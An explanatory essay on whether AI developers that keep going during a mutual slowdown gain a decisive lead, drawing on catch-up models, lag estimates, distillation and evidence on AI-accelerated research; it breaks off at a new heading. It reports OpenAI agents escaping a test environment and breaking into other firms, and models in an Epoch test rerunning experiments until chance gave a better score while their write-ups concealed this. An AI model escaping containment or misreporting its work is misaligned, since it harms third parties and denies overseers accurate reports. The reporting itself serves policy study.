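# The first-mover problem in a mutual AI slowdown: whether developers that keep going gain a decisive lead

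## What the problem is

Companies and governments are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that grow more capable every few months. Some of the people building them now want to slow down so that safety research and public oversight can keep up. But developers would have to trust one another, because if several hold back and one does not, that one may end up ahead. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark raised this concern in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, from the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the company that makes the Claude models. They wrote that the temptation to break a pause quietly is enormous "because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

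Favaro and Clark were writing about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and trains its own successors. They thought more time to prepare for it would probably be good. In their view, a single company could stop immediately, but this would mainly change who was in front. For a pause to be worthwhile, several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each with some way of checking on the others. They would also need rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark therefore treated the worry about being overtaken as a reason to develop ways of checking, while others treat it as a reason not to slow down at all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a fear among American labs and policymakers in the summer of 2026 that slowing down alone would let China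 take the lead.

### Three claims

The argument that runs from "could inherit the lead" to "nobody can afford to stop" contains three claims:

1. A developer that continues while others stop gains a lead.
2. That lead lasts, or is large enough while it lasts to settle the contest.
3. Therefore no developer will stop.

A developer that continues while its rivals stand still will gain ground on them, almost by definition, but whether it gains a lead depends on where it started. A leader would extend the lead it already has, while a follower would first have to catch up. In business, the "first mover" is usually the firm that enters a market before the others. Here the phrase means the developer that keeps going when the others have stopped, whether it was ahead or behind at the time.

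A developer may gain little from a lead, since rivals who notice it can resume development and learn from what the leader has done. But the lead could matter a great deal if the developer can turn it into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.

A lead can be valuable without making it certain that nobody will stop. A developer might believe it could gain the lead and still hold back, because it thinks racing is likely to end in disaster or because it expects the others to catch it cheating and respond in time. Developers can also keep going when no decisive lead is possible, since a company that wrongly expects its rival to gain one will race just as hard as a company that is right. Beliefs about the size of a lead therefore matter as much as its actual size.

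Axios compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The comparison holds only if continuing pays, which is the point in dispute. Some observers think at least one developer would keep going regardless. Scientific American quoted one reaction to the June proposal that didn't mention China at all: "Elon Musk would never slow down." At least one lab has stopped, however. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that a security breach in July 2026 had forced the company to pause its own model training, which it did without any agreement that rivals would do the same. This is weak evidence that labs would slow down for the common good, because stopping to deal with a breach is much easier to justify to investors and staff than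 giving up ground to a competitor.

### What a developer stops when it pauses

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or working code. A training run is the long computation that sets those numbers. The developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, or on tasks whose results are scored, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly after each attempt. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company or state programme that trains such models.

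An agreement can limit the size of a training run because the arithmetic operations in it can be counted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such limits for a coalition led by the United States and China, with inspectors who would track the chips and check what they are used for.

Labs use the same chips to serve customers, develop stronger models and do safety research, as the economist Gan points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A developer that honours a pause will therefore keep its data centres running, and from the outside it may look much like one that is cheating. Favaro and Clark had this in mind when they wrote that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

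A pause halts work that raises the capability of frontier models, but safety research may continue and customers can keep using existing models. Pacing is milder, because developers slow capability gains to a chosen rate without halting them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing and added that progress "will still seem fast". The commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought a July 2026 petition by lab employees drew wide support partly because its drafters wrote of pacing and avoided "pause" and "shutdown", and partly because they asked for preparations rather than an immediate change of speed.

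Restraint is unilateral when one developer slows down regardless of what the others do. In a mutual slowdown, two or more rivals pause or slow their work on condition that the others do too. Defection means continuing at full speed, openly or in secret, while the others keep to the slowdown. Verification means checking that the parties are doing what they promised.

### Two developers six months apart

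Suppose developer A has 60 points of capability, developer B has 54, and each gains one point a month. The capability gap, the current difference between them, is 6 points. The calendar lag, the time since A was at B's current capability, is six months.

If A stopped, B would probably need more than six months to draw level, because part of B's monthly point comes from A. B reads A's publications, trains on the outputs of A's models, hires A's staff and perhaps steals A's files. These gains are called diffusion, and they shrink as B runs out of things to learn. If B's own research adds 0.2 points a month, and diffusion adds 0.8 at first but shrinks in proportion to the gap, B needs about twelve months to reach 60 points. Those twelve months are B's catch-up time, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped now.

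Gan uses the same two figures, a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, for a leading and a following country. He takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose members arrived at them by judgement rather than measurement.

The table shows where the two developers stand after six months under five arrangements, with B's own research and the strength of diffusion held constant.

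| Arrangement | A's points | B's points | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 66 | 60 | 6 | 6 months | 12 months |
| A pauses alone | 60 | 58.1 | 1.9 | 7.9 months | 6 months |
| Both pause | 60 | 54 | 6 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Both agree to pause, A defects | 66 | 54 | 12 | 12 months | 16.5 months |
| Both agree to pause, B defects | 60 | 58.1 | 1.9 | 7.9 months | 6 months |

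If A cheats for six months, it doubles its lead. If B cheats for six months, it closes more than two thirds of the gap but is still behind, so it gains no lead if A discovers the breach at that point and restarts. B makes the same progress whether A pauses alone or B breaks a joint agreement, because B does the same work in both cases. But A expects B to continue only when it pauses alone, and can then choose when to restart. If A trusts an agreement that B has broken, it may wait too long.

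The table also shows that the calendar lag, which news reports usually give, is a poor measure of the gap once either side has stopped. The lag is twelve months both when the two sides honestly pause and when A cheats, but the gap is twice as wide when A cheats. When A pauses alone, the lag grows even as B narrows the gap.

In practice, the rates would change during a pause because new chips keep arriving. A follower that cheats late can therefore work faster than one that cheats early. This means the catch-up time can fall even while both sides comply and the capability gap stays the same.

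### From the 2023 letter to 2026

The first prominent proposal for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no leading lab did. The signatories saw the danger of a partial pause and wrote that the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted authorities to track large pools of computing power, but this system was to be developed during the pause, so the labs would have had to stop before anyone could check on them.

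In 2026, people inside the AI companies raised the question again. The Anthropic Institute published its paper in June, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other firms. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

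The employees reversed the order of the 2023 proposal by asking for the tools first and leaving open whether anyone should use them. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats the June proposal as a revival of the 2023 idea and rejects both, arguing that governments should regulate dangerous applications while the underlying technology improves as quickly as possible. On that view, the first-mover problem hardly arises, because there is no good reason to stop.

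### The rivals in December 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, also train large models. In *AI #197*, published on 3 December, Zvi (2026) named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and wrote that American firms' closed models, whose parameters are not public, had a large lead in capability. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, singles out three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and ByteDance (which makes the Seed models). Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier "by several months or more", so a six-month gap is a reasonable example.

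The US government could in principle compel all the American companies to slow down together, but no authority could compel both the United States and China. Goldstein notes that Favaro and Clark do not mention China, and he argues that a global pause is impossible without Beijing. He also thinks the American lead rests mainly on better access to compute and could be short-lived. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to spread useful AI through manufacturing, health care and government, rather than to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If Chan is right, China is less likely to race ahead during an American pause than many in Washington fear. But a government can change its aims quickly, and a rival planning for the worst will consider what China could do with the chips it has.

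Some defenders of smaller developers fear the opposite of what Favaro and Clark describe. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported criticism that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up. That would make sense if the rules also froze smaller firms in place, but smaller firms that were free to continue would narrow the gap.

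By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on measuring progress but disagreed on where the limit should lie, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). The United States and China had made less progress. Amodei said that the United States should pause only if China does too, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He put the chances of that at "very low" but thought it was worth trying.

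## How quickly a rival catches up with a developer that stops

Gan uses an equation to get the twelve months that developer B needed to catch up after developer A stopped. The same equation applies to a leader that only slows down, and to a leader that cheats while the followers comply.

### The follower equation

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research, and each month it also closes a fixed share of the capability gap by learning from the leader:

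follower's progress per month = a + δG

Here a is the progress from the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. For developer B, a is 0.2 points, G starts at 6 points and δ is about 13%, so diffusion adds 0.8 points a month at first. If B passes A, diffusion ends because B has nothing left to learn from A.

When A halts, the gap shrinks at the speed at which B advances. B's own research removes 0.2 points every month, while diffusion removes 13% of whatever is left. Writing G₀ for the gap at the moment of the halt, the gap after t months is

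G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The catch-up time T* is the moment when this reaches zero:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

The ratio of the follower's two sources of progress when the leader halts is u. For B, u is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so B catches up in 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12.1 months. B closes the first half of the gap in under four months but needs more than eight for the second half, because by then it has much less to learn from A.

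If B was keeping pace with A before the halt, the calendar lag was G₀/(a + δG₀), which is six months here. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression that depends only on u:

catch-up time ÷ calendar lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

If none of the leader's advances diffuse to the follower, a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up once the leader stops. For a given gap, catching up takes longer the more the follower's progress had depended on the leader.

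Gan solved this formula for the value of u that fits both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time. That ratio of 2 requires a u of about 3.9, so diffusion must supply 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress. The share is sensitive to the lag. If catching up still takes twelve months, a four-month lag implies a share of 94% and an eight-month lag implies 58%. Gan's fuller model, in which compute grows and better models speed up research, gives 81%. Nobody has measured any of these shares. They follow from combining the AI Futures Project's two judgements.

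The rule that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap is also an assumption. If the follower instead reproduced each of the leader's advances after a fixed delay of six months, it would catch up six months after the leader stopped. Its dependence on those advances would give the leader no extra time.

### A leader that slows instead of stopping

Suppose A paces its work and advances at ν points a month. The gap then changes by ν − a − δG each month and approaches (ν − a)/δ. B overtakes A if A advances more slowly than B does through its own research and both carry on for long enough; otherwise, A stays ahead.

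| A's speed (points a month) | What happens to the 6-point gap | B's catch-up time if A later halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (full speed) | Stays at 6 | 12.1 months |
| 0.5 | Settles at 2.25 | 6.9 months |
| 0.2 (B's own research speed) | Shrinks towards zero but never closes | Falls towards zero |
| 0.1 | B overtakes after 16.5 months | None |
| 0 | B overtakes after 12.1 months | None |

A could therefore halve its speed indefinitely and stay ahead, but if it later stopped altogether, its rival would catch up much sooner.

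In Gan's fuller model, a leader that normally spends half its compute on capability research can cut that share to as little as 0.86% and keep its lead. If it cuts the share to 0.5%, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months. These figures depend on the follower being weak at its own research, which is open to doubt.

### When the leader cheats

When A secretly kept working through six months of a joint pause, its lead over B doubled. But the time B would need to catch up if A then stopped rose by only about a third, because diffusion is stronger when the gap is wider.

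A would more likely carry on, and B would resume once it found out. With both at full speed, the gap shrinks from 12 points towards its old level of 6. It is 8.7 points after six months, 7.2 after a year and 6.2 after two years. Within a year of B's return, A loses about four fifths of the lead it gained by cheating, although it can use the larger lead in the meantime.

This result holds only if B can learn from A's secret work as easily as from its public work. A developer that hid its progress would publish nothing and sell no access to its new models, so B could learn only from departing staff and theft. If secrecy halved δ for good, the gap would stay at 12 points. A could not maintain this secrecy while selling those models, since its customers would include people working for B. The calculation also holds A's research speed constant, although better models may speed up research.

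### How far behind the followers were in late 2026

The calendar lag is the easiest of these quantities to observe. Most published figures compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from when a public closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model with the same score became available. The scores came from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

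By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, even though the model gets no worse, so the result depends on the measurement date. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

Averages smooth out this effect. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

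For hacking skills the lag is longer. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks, but only one from November 2025 on longer exercises. This is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

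The measured lag also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests probably understate how far behind the follower is.

None of these is exactly the gap between China and the United States, since some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models may be closed. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, whether between open and closed models or between Chinese and American ones. People had previously argued over six to nine months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted the release with Amodei's statement ten weeks earlier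 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The two estimates are compatible, because Kimi K3's strong general scores are weak evidence of its hacking ability, and Barry's figure for a later Chinese model falls within Amodei's range.

Other sources give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage gap in test scores does not convert into months at a fixed rate. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below the best closed model and was three months behind, while Ergo scored 12% below and was six months behind.

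All these comparisons cover only public models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag may also soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on copying.

Most of these estimates lie between three and nine months. Gan's ratio turns such a lag into a catch-up time, given the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion:

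| Calendar lag | No diffusion | 50% diffusion | 80% diffusion | 95% diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6.0 months | 9.5 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12.1 months | 18.9 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18.1 months | 28.4 months |

A leader three months ahead of a very dependent follower can stop for longer before being caught than a leader six months ahead of a fairly independent one. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They argue that the important figure is the gap that would result if American companies slowed down, which depends on where Chinese capability comes from.

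### What followers take from leaders

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, practice environments bought for training models, copied outputs, espionage, researchers who return home, and the help that Chinese engineers get from using American models.

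Only part of the American contribution to Chinese progress behaves like diffusion in Gan's equation. Copying and theft do, because they yield less and less as the follower approaches the leader's level. Smuggled chips keep running after the leader halts, so they belong with the follower's own research. So does an American model that helps Chinese engineers write code, because it keeps helping even if it never improves again. Counting the whole American contribution as diffusion would therefore overestimate how long a halted leader stays ahead.

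Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI knowledge leaks so readily that when a leader speeds up, its competitors often do too. Some of it leaks through publication and open release. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods.

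Competitors can also learn that an approach works just by seeing the product, which is very hard to prevent once a model is on sale. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. Those leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can download. A lead in AI compute is more like these than a lead in algorithms is.

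Distillation is the most disputed channel. A developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers itself. Arbel and Tokson recount that Anthropic documented campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They also point out that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT.

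The account figures are good evidence of large-scale distillation, although they come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping it. They do not measure how much weaker the Chinese models would be without distillation. V3 getting its own name wrong is weaker evidence, because the web is full of ChatGPT output from which a model could learn the mistake.

tilmanr and Schaeffer think the effect is plausibly large, and they single out distillation partly because it is easier to stop than the other channels. Interconnects gave a different account of Kimi K3, as the work of a lab that had scaled up data, algorithms, architecture and training environments along known lines. It described R1 as the product of a lab that had switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies. On that account the Chinese labs' own engineering matters a good deal. But "known lines" are often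 lines that someone else explored first, and blocking distillation would not stop a lab from following them. Even if Chinese models do fall nine months behind, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the crackdown on distillation, because the chip controls are tightening at the same time.

Even a very successful crackdown on distillation might give a paused leader little extra time. In Gan's fuller model, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving all diffusion, which includes distillation, lengthens that to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

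The equation handles theft poorly, because a follower that stole a finished model could close the gap in a day. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal it, and says the leading labs are not on course to secure themselves against a state. But in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

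### Whether a follower could lead by itself

A rival can catch up with a developer that stops more easily than it can pull ahead. In Gan's fuller model, a follower that passes the frozen leader no longer benefits from diffusion of the leader's advances and must rely on its own research. That research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date, a speed the leader could match with 1.7% of its compute.

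Gan considers an extreme case in which the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader after 12 months, so it has been ahead for about two years when the leader restarts. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, but the follower's temporary lead could matter if the follower can use it.

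The 13% is also an estimate, derived from the same two judgements about the lag and the catch-up time. Parrack starts from chips and gets a figure about four times Gan's. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because research does not speed up in proportion to compute, he estimates that the American lab would work about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese lab's own research would then run at about 53% of the leader's speed.

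The difference is large enough to change the advice to a leader. Gan also tested stronger followers, keeping the lag at six months. A follower whose own research ran at 42% of the leader's speed caught up in 7.6 months, and one that ran at 71% with no diffusion took 6.0 months. Parrack's estimate falls between the two. Using Parrack's compute ratio in Gan's formula also raises the share of compute that the leader must keep on capability research from 0.86% to about 14%.

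Parrack's conversion from chips to research speed is rough, and it leaves out differences in talent and data that might slow a Chinese lab. But it starts from an estimate of compute, whereas the twelve-month catch-up time is a direct guess at the answer. A developer that stops with a six-month lead would be unwise to count on a full year before a rival catches up.

A government could also strengthen its leading developer by giving it other companies' chips. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, but the amount that goes into a single project is what matters. If China concentrated its chips better than the United States did, it could catch up or even take the lead. A state programme that broke a pause would have a strong reason to concentrate its chips.

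OpenAI's rise shows that a developer can start from someone else's published ideas and still take the lead, provided its own research is good enough to go further. Some Chinese developers have already moved ahead in particular skills. ChinaTechNews reported that GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents in June, and Interconnects noted that Kimi K3 took first place in a contest for building web interfaces. Both models trailed the best closed models overall. A single number for capability, such as the one in Gan's equation, cannot represent a follower that is behind overall but ahead in an important skill.

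## How AI that does AI research changes the size of a lead

In the examples so far, developers A and B each gained one point a month at full speed, so a month's work was worth the same whenever they did it. That may stop being true, because developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. If research speeds up as models improve, a three-month lead will amount to a growing gap in capability, and a developer that cheats for three months will also gain more.

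### The feedback loop

A developer trains a model and uses it for AI research, to write code, run experiments and repair faulty training runs. The developer therefore finds improvements sooner and builds them into the next model, which is a better researcher than the last. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026), models already do this work and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge the results. AISI thought progress could slow down as well as speed up.

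Two effects pull against each other. Better models do more research, but each improvement tends to take more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first. Growth models capture the second effect with a parameter r, the returns to research. It is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. With A for software quality and E for total effort:

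A = E^r

Suppose models do all the research, and doubling A doubles the research they do in a month on the same chips. Then E grows each month in proportion to A, which gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(1 − 1/r)

where c is a constant. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research | Months taken by the first four doublings | Progress |
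|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | Accelerates |
| r = 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Stays exponential |
| r = 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | Slows |

With r = 2, the equation produces infinitely many doublings within about 20 months. Real progress would reach some physical limit first, but a great deal of progress could happen before then.

### A three-month lag in Gan's calibration

Gan's model has a feedback loop of this kind. Its capability scale, F, runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. For a leader at full speed, the calibration amounts to

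progress per month = 0.0123 × 10^F × 2^(t/12)

where t is the number of months since the start. The factor 10^F is the feedback: the same chips produce research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The last factor reflects growing compute. Compute doubles every six months, but a developer needs four times as much of it to double its research speed, so the speed doubles once a year.

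The leader covers 1.2% of the scale a month at the start and 35% a month at the end. It takes 18 months to cover the whole scale, but covers the second half in only about the last three. The next table shows the capability gap for a follower that makes the same progress three or six months later.

| Months since the start | Leader's position on the scale | Gap at a three-month lag | Gap at a six-month lag |
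|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| 6 | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 12 | 29% | 12% | 20% |
| 15 | 49% | 20% | 32% |
| 18 | 100% | 51% | 71% |

A three-month lag is about fifteen times as large a disadvantage at the end as at the start. The follower's models are also worse at research. On the same chips, a follower three months behind has 93% of the leader's research productivity at the start and 31% at the end.

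Gan assumed this acceleration rather than estimated it. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the tenfold gain is Gan's own choice. The equation also leaves out diminishing returns, since a step near the top of the scale takes no more research than one near the bottom. The calibration therefore shows how large the effect could be if the loop is strong, which depends on what is happening inside the labs.

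### Evidence from inside Anthropic

After an unusually close look at Anthropic in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

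Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

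Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models rule out that reading, but rivals do not normally see them.

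Rivals also have to interpret what a developer says about itself. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was consistent with these numbers, but a competitor could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup.

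Reasoning models are another possible cause of faster progress. Epoch AI found that capabilities had improved two to three times as fast since these models arrived, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Their arrival cannot easily explain METR's result, because OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, before most of METR's comparison period. Better ways of training them could still have contributed.

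METR's work on time horizons supports the same conclusion. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 Anthropic said that horizons were doubling about every four months, compared with every seven in earlier years. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, a follower six months behind a 27-hour model has a horizon of about 8.5 hours. At the old seven-month rate, its horizon would be about 15 hours. A follower whose lag stays constant is therefore falling further behind in the work its models can do. However, most of these tasks involve software, and horizons in other fields may differ.

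### From more code to more research

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. The company warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since developers often overestimate how much AI helps them.

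Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This factor barely changes if code and other work are poor substitutes for each other, because researchers then shift their time to the work that limits their output. It falls to around two if AI's code is nearly twice as long for the same function. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, and some colleagues disagreed with the approach.

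Other tests at the company compared models with people more directly:

- Claude models had to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- Teams of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the difference between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, against 23% for two human researchers. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.
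- Models proposed the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time.

These results suggest that Claude was very good at reaching a goal someone else had set, and weaker at deciding what to try.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the whole research process that Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Epoch AI gave two models a strong existing training method and asked them to invent a better one. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a human method, from a recent paper neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the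 researchers adjusted for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups largely concealed this.

Newer models that probably knew the paper did better but still fell short of the original result, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea. The test covered only one invention, and the models might have done better on another. The finding is compatible with METR's, because a model can speed up a research team a great deal without being able to replace it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

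OpenAI is also using AI to do AI research. The Decoder reported that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. If rivals speed up together in this way, each would gain more by cheating on a slowdown, but who is ahead would not change.

### Whether compute holds research back

The main reason to doubt a runaway loop is that AI researchers need experiments, and experiments need chips. Doing the thinking and coding ten times as fast does not make a training run finish ten times as soon. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

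research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute held constant, 2.8 times as much labour gives only 1.77 times as much research, and ten times as much labour gives 3.5 times. The formula also makes it harder for progress to accelerate without more chips, because r in the growth equation then has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

Bottlenecks can be stricter than this. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If a quarter of the work stays at its old pace, the whole process can become at most four times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

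In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) accepts that experiments matter but draws the opposite conclusion. Capability comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so AI that doubles the overall rate of progress must be making algorithms improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. On this reasoning, AI has so far overcome real bottlenecks, and better models will overcome more.

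Kwa estimates that the supply of chips is also tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula would make research 1.6 times faster each year even if labour stayed the same. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's view is some evidence because it had seen the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

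A year of progress at twice the old speed doesn't settle the dispute, because it could happen whether r is 1 or 2. If r is 1, compute grows steadily and Greenblatt's formula holds, then software progress rises to about 2.2 times its old rate when AI takes over from a fixed number of human researchers, and it stays there. If r is 2, the same takeover leads to runaway acceleration. The year or two after the doubling will therefore be much more informative.

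### What a few months of defection would gain

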